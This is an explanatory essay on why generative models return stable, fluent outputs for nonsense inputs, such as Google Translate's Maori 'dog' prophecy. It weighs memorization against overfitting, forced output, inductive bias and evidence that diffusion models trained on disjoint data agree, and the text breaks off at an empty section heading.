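# Why generative models give stable but meaningless outputs to nonsense inputs: overfitting and its rivals

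## Stable outputs from nonsense inputs, and the explanations on offer

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of texts, images or recordings and produces new ones of the same kind. When given a meaningless input, such as an invented word, a repeated syllable or a recording of silence, many models return something fluent and well formed that has no visible connection to the input, instead of rejecting it or returning noise. They often return the same thing every time.

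The best-known case comes from Google Translate. In July 2018 Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, reported that typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a short prophecy. It began with the Doomsday Clock at "three minutes at twelve" and ended with "the end times and Jesus' return". Strings of "ag", entered as Somali, produced English text about cubits and the sons of Gershon, a clan in the Old Testament. The Independent got the same prophecy by typing "dog" 18 times, and every example it tried still worked, though Google seemed to have fixed some that users had reported earlier.

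Two specialists gave Motherboard different explanations. Alexander Rush, then an assistant professor at Harvard who studied machine translation, pointed to Google's switch a few years earlier to neural machine translation, in which a network learns from large numbers of texts paired with their translations. Nearly all of those texts look like human language, so training pushes the network to produce something that looks like human language "at all costs". Given a very different input, Rush said, the network will still produce fluent text, but the result will be "not at all connected to the input". Sean Colbath, who worked on machine translation at BBN Technologies, focused on the languages that produced the strange outputs. Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have little translated text, and the Bible exists in a great many languages. If Google had trained on it, the model might be reproducing "a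 piece of its training". Rush agreed that this could explain some of the outputs. Google's spokesperson said that nonsense inputs produce nonsense outputs, and declined to say whether the training material included religious texts.

The outputs give mixed evidence of copying. Motherboard found Bible passages that some of the Somali results resemble, including Exodus 27:18 for the hundred cubits and Numbers 3:18 for the sons of Gershon. But Kelleher's (2018) Fortune article, *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, quotes a translation of repeated "ag" that puts the sons of Gershon at 150,000, while the Book of Numbers counts 7,500. The sentence is biblical in style, but the model cannot have copied it whole from scripture. The Doomsday Clock prophecy is not scripture either, since the clock dates from 1947. Its wording is specific enough to read like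 something a person once wrote on a web page, but Motherboard did not trace it to one.

### Terms

van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, describe the goal of generative modeling as learning the distribution of a data set: roughly, which kinds of example are common in it, which are rare and which practically never occur. The training distribution is that pattern for the data a given model learned from. An input unlike anything in it, such as nineteen dogs presented as a Maori sentence, is out-of-distribution.

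Before a model processes text, a preliminary step splits it into tokens, which are often fragments of words. Google called them "wordpieces" in its 2016 translation system, as the linguistics blog Language Log explained in *Electric sheep*, a 2017 post about an earlier wave of odd translations. A model can usually process an invented word because the word splits into fragments that the model has numbers for. Those numbers are the token's embedding, a long list that training adjusts until tokens with similar uses have similar lists. Whole texts and images can have embeddings too. Everything after this step is arithmetic on the lists, which gives a result whatever the input was.

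A text model outputs a probability for each possible next token. A sampler draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture. In both cases a single number, the sampling seed, fixes the random choices. Translation systems commonly search for the most probable wording without any random draw, which would explain why a reporter and a reader in different places could get the same prophecy.

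People often conflate overfitting and memorization, the two terms that matter most for the argument. A model overfits when it fits accidents of its training sample at the expense of patterns that hold for new data. Developers detect this when the model keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on data they held back. An output is memorized if it depends on one or a few specific training examples and would change if they were removed. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of a cat picture labeled "chair". A model trained on the picture can answer "chair" when given the picture again, but it would not if the picture had been missing from the training set.

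*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) makes a measurement out of this. Train many models on different subsets of the data, then compare the models whose subset contained an example $x$ with the models whose subset did not:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(f_S, x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[M(f_{S'}, x)]$$

Here $f_S$ is the model trained on subset $S$, $M$ measures how well a model does on $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over subsets. Van den Burg and Williams make the same kind of comparison for generative models, but they use the difference in the log probabilities that the models assign to $x$. A score of 10 then means that including $x$ in training made it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable.

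Their paper also explains that a model can memorize without overfitting, because overfitting is a property of the whole model while memorization is local. Where the training data are dense, many similar examples support the learned distribution, so removing one changes little. Where the data are sparse, a single example may support all the probability nearby, and whatever the model generates there will resemble it. One model can therefore generalize well in one region and memorize in another, with no gap between its average scores on training data and new data.

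Experiments on language models support this, though what counts as memorization is open to some argument. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) defined the start of overfitting as the first pass through the data at which predictions on held-back text got worse. Larger models had generally memorized more of their training text before that point. The paper's measure of memorization is generous because it counts a context as memorized whenever the model's top guess for the next token is right, and a good model guesses many tokens right in text it has never seen. Good guessing is a less likely explanation for a result in *Democratizing AI* (2025), in which a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) could reproduce the last 50 tokens of articles exactly after a single exposure. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural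 Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models emit more memorized text when they are larger, when an example is repeated more often in the data, and when the prompt is longer. If Colbath's guess is right, repetition is a likely reason, because Bible verses appear all over the web.

No large model has room to memorize everything. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, it can store about 3.6 gigabytes, while one such model was trained on roughly 7 terabytes of text. Most examples therefore leave no separate trace. Morris and colleagues also warn that an output alone doesn't prove memorization. Users can coerce a language model into producing almost any string, and a model that adds two numbers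 correctly may not have had that sum in its training data. Similarly, a line about the sons of Gershon may come from one memorized verse or from general patterns in biblical prose. Retraining the model without the verse would show which, but nobody outside Google could do that.

### What "stable" and "meaningless" can mean

In the weakest kind of stability, a model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input and the same seed. Any fixed computation does this, so we can't infer anything from it about what the model has learned. The Maori prophecy was stable at least in this sense, and much of the public astonishment was only about this repeatability.

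Outputs that resemble each other across random seeds are more informative. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 kept drawing birds for a made-up word. The random choices differ from picture to picture, so the recurring subject must come from something about the input or from the model's general tendencies.

Many unrelated inputs may also lead to one output. Google Translate showed only a mild form of this. In the example that *Electric sheep* discusses, 18 to 24 repetitions of a two-character Thai sequence all gave "This is how it is supposed to be", but those inputs are very similar, and 25 repetitions gave something else. Strings with less in common gave different outputs. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Your gigantic crocodile!* (2017) entered rows of one Korean letter and got mostly "Klitschko" and "Whistler", depending on the length, while rows of another letter gave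 "Prohibited", "Ancestry" and "Pros and Cons".

Finally, separately trained models may agree. Each training run has different random starting weights and a different order of data. If two runs on the same data give the same answer to the same nonsense, the cause lies in the data or the design, not in chance differences between runs. The evidence from Google Translate is suggestive at best. Language Log's *More Google Translate hallucinations on YouTube* (2018) noted that favorite examples often stopped working, apparently because continued training had replaced one set of strange outputs with another. But outsiders could not see what Google had changed, and Motherboard's example disappeared after Motherboard sent it to Google. Other examples have lasted for years. *Translategate* (Alex, 2025) still found odd English translations from Somali and Bulgarian after Google had rebuilt the system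 at least once.

"Meaningless" is ambiguous as well. An output may really be unrelated to the input, which is how Rush read the prophecy. Or it may have a relation to the input that people fail to see. Caswell and Liang (2020), in *Recent Advances in Google Translate*, report that an older model turned a row of one Telugu character, pronounced "sh", into "Shenzhen Shenzhen Shaw International Airport (SSH)". The airport is an invention, but the sound has plainly carried over. (The model that replaced it returned a row of "sh".)

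Pew Research Center's *How a glitch in an online survey replaced the word ‘yes’* (2025) describes a puzzle that may belong here too. When set to treat "yes" as Spanish, Google Translate rendered it in English as "forks", which Pew took for a bizarre error. But "yes" is also a Spanish word, the plural of *ye*, a name for the letter Y. One guess is that the translation comes from the letter's shape, which resembles a fork in a road. The example shows how easily an output can seem meaningless to someone who lacks one fact.

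### Five explanations

Some of the explanations below are compatible, since one may explain why the model answers at all and another why it gives that particular answer.

Colbath's remark is a version of the overfitting explanation, in which a nonsense input triggers memorized training material and the model outputs it, whole or garbled. "Overfitting" is a loose name for this, because a model can memorize without overfitting. For the explanation to be right, the output must depend on particular training examples and change if the model is trained without them.

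Rush's remark is a version of the forced-output explanation. The model has to map every input to some familiar kind of output, and its training included no examples in which the right response was to decline. A nonsense input therefore produces an arbitrary output, which is stable because the trained network is a fixed function.

The fallback explanation is that an unfamiliar input carries little signal through the network, which then gives its average or default answer, the one that suits the training data when the input provides no useful information. Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, came close to this view in The Verge's 2019 interview *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language*. Hughes said that a model given gibberish typically picks "something that's common in the training data", so a system trained on legal documents would have produced legalese.

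According to the learned-association explanation, the input is not nonsense to the model, because its fragments, sounds or spelling patterns occurred in training alongside certain kinds of content. The output follows those statistical associations, as with the "sh" in Shenzhen.

The under-training explanation applies to inputs containing tokens that rarely appeared in training. A token's embedding changes mainly when the token occurs in the training data, so the embedding of a very rare token may stay close to its random initial values. Those values are fixed once training ends, so the model's response to the token would be repeatable but would not reflect the token's meaning.

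## What theory says about inputs far from the training data

A version of Rush's explanation came up again in 2022, when Hacker News users discussed the made-up words that DALL-E 2 seemed to understand. One commenter wrote that gibberish "has to map somewhere" in the model's space of concepts. Another disagreed, writing that DALL-E 2 does map every input to some output, but that nothing about the task requires a model to do so and that doing so is "a terrible idea".

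### The forced-output argument

Suppose a trained network is a function that gives an output for every input it can read, and all its outputs are of familiar kinds, such as fluent sentences or recognizable pictures. Then a nonsense input must also produce something familiar.

The network produces an output for every input, because everything after the embeddings is arithmetic, with no step that rejects an input. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, write that a network far from its training data "does not fail to answer", because it performs the same operation there as on familiar input.

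The claim that the outputs are always familiar needs more support. It is true for a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, because its output layer has only two options. But an image generator's output layer allows any grid of pixels, including static, and a language model can emit its tokens in any order. If a made-up word gives a clean picture of a bird, the restriction to clean pictures must come from training, where outputs were checked only for normal inputs. One Hacker News user asked why gibberish couldn't lead to noise, or to vaguely real-looking objects that resemble nothing in particular, and logic alone doesn't rule out either result.

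*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) offers a reason why flow-matching models can produce plausible outputs from invalid inputs. These models move random noise step by step toward a finished output, along a path steered by a condition, such as today's weather map. Training makes the paths efficient for valid conditions. Networks also tend to learn smooth functions, so a slightly invalid condition gets nearly the same path as its valid neighbors, and the result looks plausible. The paper proves a limit on how much the path can change between two conditions, but the limit grows with the distance between them, so the proof is informative only about nearby conditions.

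Experiments by Tsakonas and colleagues support the view that silent answering is a design choice, since they could train models to flag nonsense, at least in the settings they tested. In one experiment, conditions on a spiral were valid and those elsewhere in the surrounding square were invalid. They measured how much each path bent, and how often an invalid condition gave a more bent path than a valid one. For a standard model this happened about half the time, so the bending was useless as a warning. When they trained a model with an added penalty for taking efficient paths under invalid conditions, the figure rose to 98%. In a similar task where they also measured accuracy on valid inputs, the penalty barely reduced it. The penalty worked less well when invalid inputs looked like valid ones. For a model that expected handwritten digits and got Japanese characters, the figure was 86 to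 89%.

Even if both premises hold, they don't explain why a nonsense input gives similar outputs from one seed to the next. Suppose a generator computes an output $F(c, z)$ from an input $c$ and random noise $z$. The same $c$ and $z$ always give the same output, but the premises don't imply that $F(c, z_1)$ resembles $F(c, z_2)$. A model could satisfy both premises and still give unrelated pictures for the same made-up word whenever the seed changed. Someone in the Hacker News discussion raised this objection too. The premises also don't explain why a given word yields birds rather than bicycles.

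### Overconstrained or underconstrained?

A large network is underconstrained on inputs far from its training data. Training restricts the kind of output it gives, but puts almost no condition on which output should go with such an input, so many functions that differ on these inputs would have served equally well. Although the network must answer everything in familiar terms, it is not "overconstrained" in the mathematical sense. That word describes a problem with more conditions than unknowns, such as finding one number $x$ for which $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, and such a problem usually has no solution.

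Suppose the training data consist of two points: the answer at 0 is 0, and the answer at 1 is 1. Two functions that fit them perfectly are

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = x + 0.1\,x(x-1).$$

At $x = 10$, $f$ gives 10 and $g$ gives 19. Both answers are perfectly repeatable, but the data don't favor either. Testing on new points between 0 and 1 hardly helps, since the two functions never differ there by more than 0.025. If we replace the 0.1 in $g$ with any other number between −0.1 and 0.1, the function stays that close to $f$ between 0 and 1, but its value at 10 can be anything from 1 to 19.

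Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show the same thing with real networks. They trained two identical networks to predict $\sin(x)$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. One received $x$, and the other received the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. Both had an error of 0.3% inside the training range. Between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, the error of the network that received $x$ rose to 155.9%. The other network's error stayed at 0.3% because its new inputs lay on the same circle as its training inputs.

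They also prove a limit on what any test inside the training range can reveal. Take two candidate functions whose typical difference there is $\varepsilon$, and $n$ observations with noise of size $\sigma$. For at least one of the candidates, the chance of identifying it correctly is no more than

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 observations, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, that is about 60%, barely better than guessing. More data help, but the two functions may differ enormously outside the range however small $\varepsilon$ is. The problem is common in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found models in medical imaging, language processing and other fields that scored equally well on held-back data and then behaved very differently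 in use.

Extra assumptions can remove the ambiguity. If we know the true function is a straight line, two points determine it. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that accurate prediction well beyond the training range is possible for a class of extremely smooth functions, given a rough idea of where the new inputs will lie. But that result is about problems with a right answer, so it doesn't apply to made-up words, which have none.

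Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a language model on strings made of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. A prompt such as "abaa" can't be the beginning of any such string, so the training distribution doesn't define a correct continuation, but the model produces one anyway. In 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds, the completed string still had equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s. They then trained two more models with extra data that encouraged or discouraged such balanced completions. All three models did equally well on normal test strings but behaved very differently on impossible prompts like "abaa".

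So neither the training data nor good test scores required the original model to balance its letters. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this balancing to inductive bias, the tendency of a network's design and training procedure to favor some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Two separately trained models could therefore give the same output for a nonsense word because they share a design, even if neither has memorized anything about it.

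### How networks extend what they learned

Inductive bias is easiest to see in small networks. Rocha and colleagues trained three of them on $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3, changing only the activation function, the simple nonlinear step between layers. All three fitted the training range almost exactly. Outside that range, a network with the common ReLU activation, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, continues in a straight line. For $x$ above 3, the line is roughly $6x - 9$, which gives about 27 at $x = 6$ instead of 36. The network with a sigmoid activation, which flattens out in both directions, leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The network with GELU, which is common in language models, gave about 1,100 at $x = 200$ instead of 40,000.

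No training example had an answer above 9, so none of these outputs was copied from the training data. They are repeatable and wrong, and they result from the network's design, as we would expect from the forced-output explanation.

Straight-line growth could also make an output stable across seeds. Suppose that when an input is a distance $x$ from the data, a language model's scores for two possible next tokens are $2x$ and $x$. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities with odds of $e^x$ to 1, which is about 3 to 1 at $x = 1$ and 22,000 to 1 at $x = 10$. At $x = 10$, nearly every seed picks the same token, though no training example supports the choice. In earlier work reviewed by Rocha and colleagues, Hein and colleagues showed that ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident far from their data.

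It is unclear how far this carries over to large models, because they usually contain layer normalization or a similar step, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that one such step in an infinitely wide network keeps the output, averaged over the random starting weights, bounded however far the input is from the training data. Without that step, some training sets make the output grow without limit as the input moves farther away. A network with bounded outputs may instead drift toward an average answer.

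Ziomek and colleagues also prove that, even with layer normalization, some settings of the weights fit the training data as well as possible and still give outputs of any size elsewhere. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee the bound, which depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

### A predictor that copies

Nothing so far is evidence against the overfitting explanation, because a model that memorizes its training data also gives an output for every input. For example, kernel regression stores the training examples and predicts a weighted average of their outputs. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) gives a common choice of weight, $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the new input to the stored example.

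Suppose the predictor stores one example at 0 and one at 1, and the input is $x = 10$. The distances are 10 and 9, so the weights are $e^{-50}$ and $e^{-40.5}$. Both are tiny, but the average depends only on their ratio, which is $e^{9.5}$, or about 13,000 to 1. The output is therefore nearly a copy of what the predictor stored at 1. In general the ratio is $e^{x - 0.5}$, so the output gets closer to an exact copy as $x$ moves further above the stored examples. At $x = 0.5$ the predictor blends the two examples equally, and at $x = 2$ the nearer one outweighs the other by only about 4.5 to 1.

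This output counts as memorized because it depends on one training example. If we delete the example at 1, the answer at 10 becomes whatever the predictor stored at 0. By contrast, a straight line fitted to a thousand points barely changes if we delete one of them.

Small changes to the predictor can stop it from copying. If the weights fall off ten times more slowly with distance, the ratio at $x = 10$ drops to about 1.1 to 1, and the output is nearly the average of the two examples. If the predictor adds up the weighted examples without dividing by the total weight, the output is practically zero, whatever examples it has stored. We therefore can't predict from an input's distance alone whether a model will copy an example or return a default.

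Real networks don't keep a list of examples, but the theory that Ziomek and colleagues use describes a trained network in related terms. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the training inputs and their correct answers, and $f_0$ the network before training. After training, its output for a new input $x$ is

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,\bigl(Y - f_0(X)\bigr).$$

Here $\Theta$ measures the similarity of two inputs by how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. If $x$ is not similar to any training input, the second term vanishes and leaves $f_0(x)$, which comes from the random starting weights. This case is close to the under-training explanation. If $x$ is similar to a single training input, that input dominates the second term, much as in the predictor that copies. If $x$ is similar to many, the output reflects whatever they have in common, as the learned-association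 explanation holds.

The formula also implies that separate training runs should disagree about inputs where training had no effect on the output, and agree more where the training data determine the answer. This is because the starting output $f_0$ differs from run to run and averages out to zero, while the part that depends on the data and the design remains. The formula is exact only for infinitely wide networks under idealized training, so for real models this is a prediction to test. A similar measure of closeness does seem to matter in ordinary networks. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports higher accuracy on new inputs that are closer to the training data by that measure.

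### What counts as far away

We can easily see that 10 is far from 0 and 1 on a number line, but we need a definition to say whether a photograph with thousands of pixels is far from the training data. One possible definition uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every example. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under this definition, a model interpolates when a new input is inside the hull and extrapolates when it is outside.

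Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that practically every new input calls for extrapolation, if that means predicting outside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the convex hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to 0 if $N$ is below $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 1 if $N$ is above it. For $d = 100$, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. It is so high because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, where a new point is likely to lie beyond all the others in some direction.

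Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took embeddings from an image network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and kept only some of the 512 numbers in each. When they kept 10 numbers, 90% of new ImageNet photographs fell inside the hull of the training set. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometric result but objected to the choice of coordinates. Compressing the internal activity of small image classifiers to 8 numbers, or even 4, preserved their accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data. Being inside the hull was a poor guide to whether a classifier got an image right, and closeness to training examples was a better one.

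The hull result complicates the term "out-of-distribution". Some researchers define it as falling outside the hull. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes this practice but warns that in high dimensions most points fall outside. By this definition, an ordinary new photograph of a cat would be as out-of-distribution as a screen of static, and the term would no longer distinguish nonsense from ordinary inputs. The essay *Can DALL·E Create New Styles?* draws the opposite conclusion from the same geometry, that in such spaces "everything is 'interpolation' because everything is an 'outlier'". The term is more useful if it keeps its literal meaning, under which the new cat photograph is in-distribution and the word "dog" typed nineteen times and presented as Maori is not.

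A made-up word, however, consists of tokens from a fixed list, and the model has an embedding for each. Only the combination is new, so the word isn't far from the data in the way that 10 is far from 0 and 1. An out-of-distribution input can also have an internal representation similar to those of training inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, and its internal representations of the two overlapped so much that a standard distance measure separated dogs from the training classes barely better than chance. The representation of a made-up word may overlap with those of familiar words in the same way.

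## Retraining image generators on different data

The formula for very wide networks predicts that separately trained models give similar outputs for the same input to the extent that the training data and the design determine the output. Researchers have tested a similar prediction on diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. They trained pairs of models on different pictures and compared the images the two models in each pair generated from the same noise.

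### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

To train a diffusion model, developers take a picture $x$, add noise to it, and adjust a network so that it recovers the original as closely as possible. The noisy picture is

$$y = x + \sigma z,$$

where $z$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, one per pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. Training covers every level from faint grain to noise that drowns the picture. Many clean pictures could have produced the same $y$, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. From heavy noise, a network trained on faces therefore returns a blurry average face. From light noise it returns a sharp and specific one.

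Generation starts from pure noise. The sampler computes the network's guess, moves the picture a small part of the way toward it, and repeats this until little noise is left. The early steps set the picture's layout and the later ones fill in detail.

For an 80 by 80 pixel grayscale picture, the starting noise is 6,400 random numbers. They hold no information about the training data, so experimenters can give the same numbers to any two models that make pictures of that size. Many samplers use no randomness after the start, and if one does, experimenters can give both models the same draws. Two models that have learned the same distribution should then produce the same picture, because the distribution determines the best guess at every noise level and the guesses determine the path from noise to picture.

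In practice, training uses a finite set of pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The guess with the lowest possible error on that set is

$$D(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is the kernel regression from the last section, with the noise level setting how fast the weights fall off. With heavy noise the guess is close to the average of the whole training set, and with light noise it is nearly a copy of the closest picture, so the path ends at a training picture. A model that minimized its training error perfectly would therefore output only training pictures. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) point out in *Beyond Sample Copying* that real models can make new pictures only because they fall short of that optimum.

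### Same noise, different training pictures

When two models trained on non-overlapping sets of pictures start from the same noise, their outputs should differ if each model has memorized its own set, since they have no pictures in common to copy. The outputs should match if both models have learned what the two sets share.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues ran this test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They removed near-duplicates, drew pairs of non-overlapping subsets of 1 to 100,000 faces each, and trained a network with 7.6 million parameters on each subset. With up to 100 faces, the models produced near copies of their own training pictures, so the two outputs from the same noise showed different people. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training pictures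 but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the closest pictures in either training set. At that size, the error on training pictures matched the error on new ones at every noise level, so by the usual measure the models were not overfitting.

The agreement also appeared with photographs of bedrooms and with a second, smaller network. For some starting noises, though, the two paths split about halfway and ended at different faces.

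This test needs different training sets because models trained on the same data can agree whether they make new pictures or memorize old ones. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each pair of models received the same 10,000 noises, and the researchers counted how often a copy-detection program gave the two resulting pictures a similarity above 0.6. Among seven well-known models with different designs and training methods, even the least similar pair matched about 70% of the time. These models were making new pictures. Large models trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 also agreed with each other, but because they had all memorized the same pictures. Their outputs closely matched those computed from the formula for $D(y)$ above.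 At dataset sizes in between, agreement was lower.

Models trained on the same data can agree because they memorized it or because they generalized from it, and we can't tell which without comparing their outputs with the training set. When the training sets don't overlap, memorization doesn't explain the agreement.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model entirely on 50,000 pictures generated by another model. Given the same noise, the two models produced matching pictures 80% of the time. The second model had recovered most of the first model's mapping from noise to pictures without training on any real photographs.

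### When memorization sets in

Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared finished models. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, followed two models through training, each on its own set of 2,048 CelebA faces. They used the same starting noise and the same later random draws for both models. Early in training, the two models generated nearly identical faces. After a certain point the faces began to differ, and each model's outputs became increasingly similar to its own training pictures. The same pair of models would therefore have passed the test early in training and failed it later.

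At any checkpoint, each model would have returned the same face every time for the same noise and the same later random draws, both before and after it started memorizing. Repeatability in a single model is therefore no evidence for or against copying.

Favero and colleagues found that the training time before memorization starts grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. They trained models with about half a billion parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures, each for 262,144 steps. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 100% for the smaller sets to 1% for the largest. They found the same pattern in a diffusion model that generates text, and in the image generator Stable Diffusion when they trained it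 further on a small set of pictures.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, independently found the same rule using a network of 4 million parameters and small grayscale faces. The network made good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size $n$ of the training set, and began copying training faces after about $300n$ steps. Copying therefore began at roughly 300,000 steps with 1,024 faces and 2.5 million with 8,192, so developers with more data have a much longer period in which they can stop training and get new pictures. By this arithmetic, a model trained on fewer than about 330 faces would start copying before it could make good pictures.

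Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether small training sets lead to copying because the model goes through each picture more often. They used the whole training set in every step, so all their models had processed each picture equally often. Memorization still came later with larger sets, which ruled out this explanation. They propose that the function $D(y)$ has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part, which depends on exactly where the individual training pictures lie. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and more training pictures make the jagged part slower to learn. Beyond a certain number of pictures, the network has too few parameters to represent the jagged part, so it never memorizes the set, however long it trains.

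The change from generalizing to copying is also gradual. Bonnaire and colleagues saw the error on new pictures start to rise some time before copies appeared, so a model can overfit for a while and still make only new pictures. Kaiser and Kollmann found that strong published models, including some trained on ImageNet, remove noise better from training pictures than from held-back ones, mainly at intermediate noise levels. The gap grew with longer training and larger models. As training went on, the network's intermediate estimates during generation also moved closer to training pictures relative to held-back ones, although their similarity to the held-back pictures did not fall.

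### How far the agreement goes

The disjoint-data tests above start from pure noise. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, instead added a chosen amount of noise to clean faces and compared two models trained on non-overlapping sets of 100,000 CelebA faces. They measured the cosine similarity between the directions in which the two models moved the picture. This is 1 for identical directions and, in a space of 6,400 dimensions, very close to 0 for two random ones. The similarity was close to 1 with heavy noise. At the lowest noise level, a thousandth of the brightness range, it fell to 0.55, which is still far above chance, and the finished pictures looked alike. The two models had learned the same broad structure of faces, but their fine corrections still depended partly on which faces were in the training set.

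Another of their experiments shows how an image generator would behave if the overfitting explanation were right. They trained a model on only 10 faces, added moderate noise to a picture, had the model remove it, and then repeated both steps. Training pictures came back almost unchanged both times. For faces outside the training set, the first output was far from the original, but the second was close to the first. Pavlova and Wei infer that the model had replaced the unfamiliar face with one of its 10 training faces and then returned to that same face. Here, memorization did produce a stable output from an unfamiliar input. In a model trained on 100,000 faces, the two outputs differed much more, and training pictures no longer came back almost unchanged.

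### Why separately trained models agree

Much of the agreement comes from very simple statistics. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) split a collection of face images into two sets of 30,000. They trained two models on each set, a convolutional network, which combines neighboring pixels, and a transformer, the design behind most language models. Given the same noise, all four models produced similar faces, and the outputs of models trained on different sets resembled each other more than they resembled their nearest training images.

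They then computed what a much simpler model would produce if it had only the average picture and the covariance, which records how pixels vary together. For starting noise $x_T$ with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, its output is

$$x_0 = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\,(\Sigma + \sigma_T^2 I)^{-1/2}\,(x_T - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average picture, $\Sigma$ the covariance and $I$ the identity matrix. When the starting noise is much larger than the variation among the pictures, the formula has a simple meaning. Suppose one of the main ways in which faces differ is overall brightness, with a standard deviation of 20 units. If the noise happens to lie 1.5 standard deviations toward the bright side, the face comes out about 30 units brighter than average. The formula does the same for every other direction in which faces vary.

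Two large random samples of faces have almost the same average and covariance, so this simple model gives almost the same output for both. Its outputs also looked broadly like those of the four networks. It explains only part of the networks' behavior, since they use more than these two statistics. Networks trained on the two samples gave more similar outputs for noises where a network stayed close to the simple model, but the correlation was only 0.24.

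Wang and colleagues also deliberately split the data into two sets with different averages or amounts of variation. Models trained on these sets agreed much less. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove memorization either, because the models may have learned real differences between their training sets.

The design of the network also matters. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks removed noise by keeping wave-like patterns that follow the outlines in a picture and shrinking the rest, even when this was a disadvantage. In one experiment, the pictures were disks that varied in only five ways. The best method for light noise would keep just five patterns, but the network kept extra wave-like ones. In another, they shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way. This loses no information, but the network performed much worse. They conclude that the design favors functions that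 suit photographs, which is why 100,000 pictures are enough for two models to converge.

This explanation may apply only to some network designs. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports more evidence of wave-like patterns in convolutional networks, but transformers do not appear to be biased toward them. Since both kinds of network still turn the same noise into similar pictures, a shared bias toward such patterns can't fully explain the similarity.

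Zhang and colleagues did not find this agreement in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that turns noise into a picture in a single pass. They take this as a sign that those networks fail to learn the underlying distribution. Wang and colleagues give a simpler reason. The noise distribution is the same in every direction, so we could rotate the noise and attach each picture to a different noise input without changing which pictures the model makes or how often. Adversarial training does not favor one assignment over another, whereas a diffusion model has to learn the right guess at every noise level. A single trained adversarial network still produces the same picture whenever it is given the same noise. Its mapping from noise to pictures is therefore stable but partly arbitrary, even if it has memorized nothing.

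### From noise to nonsense prompts

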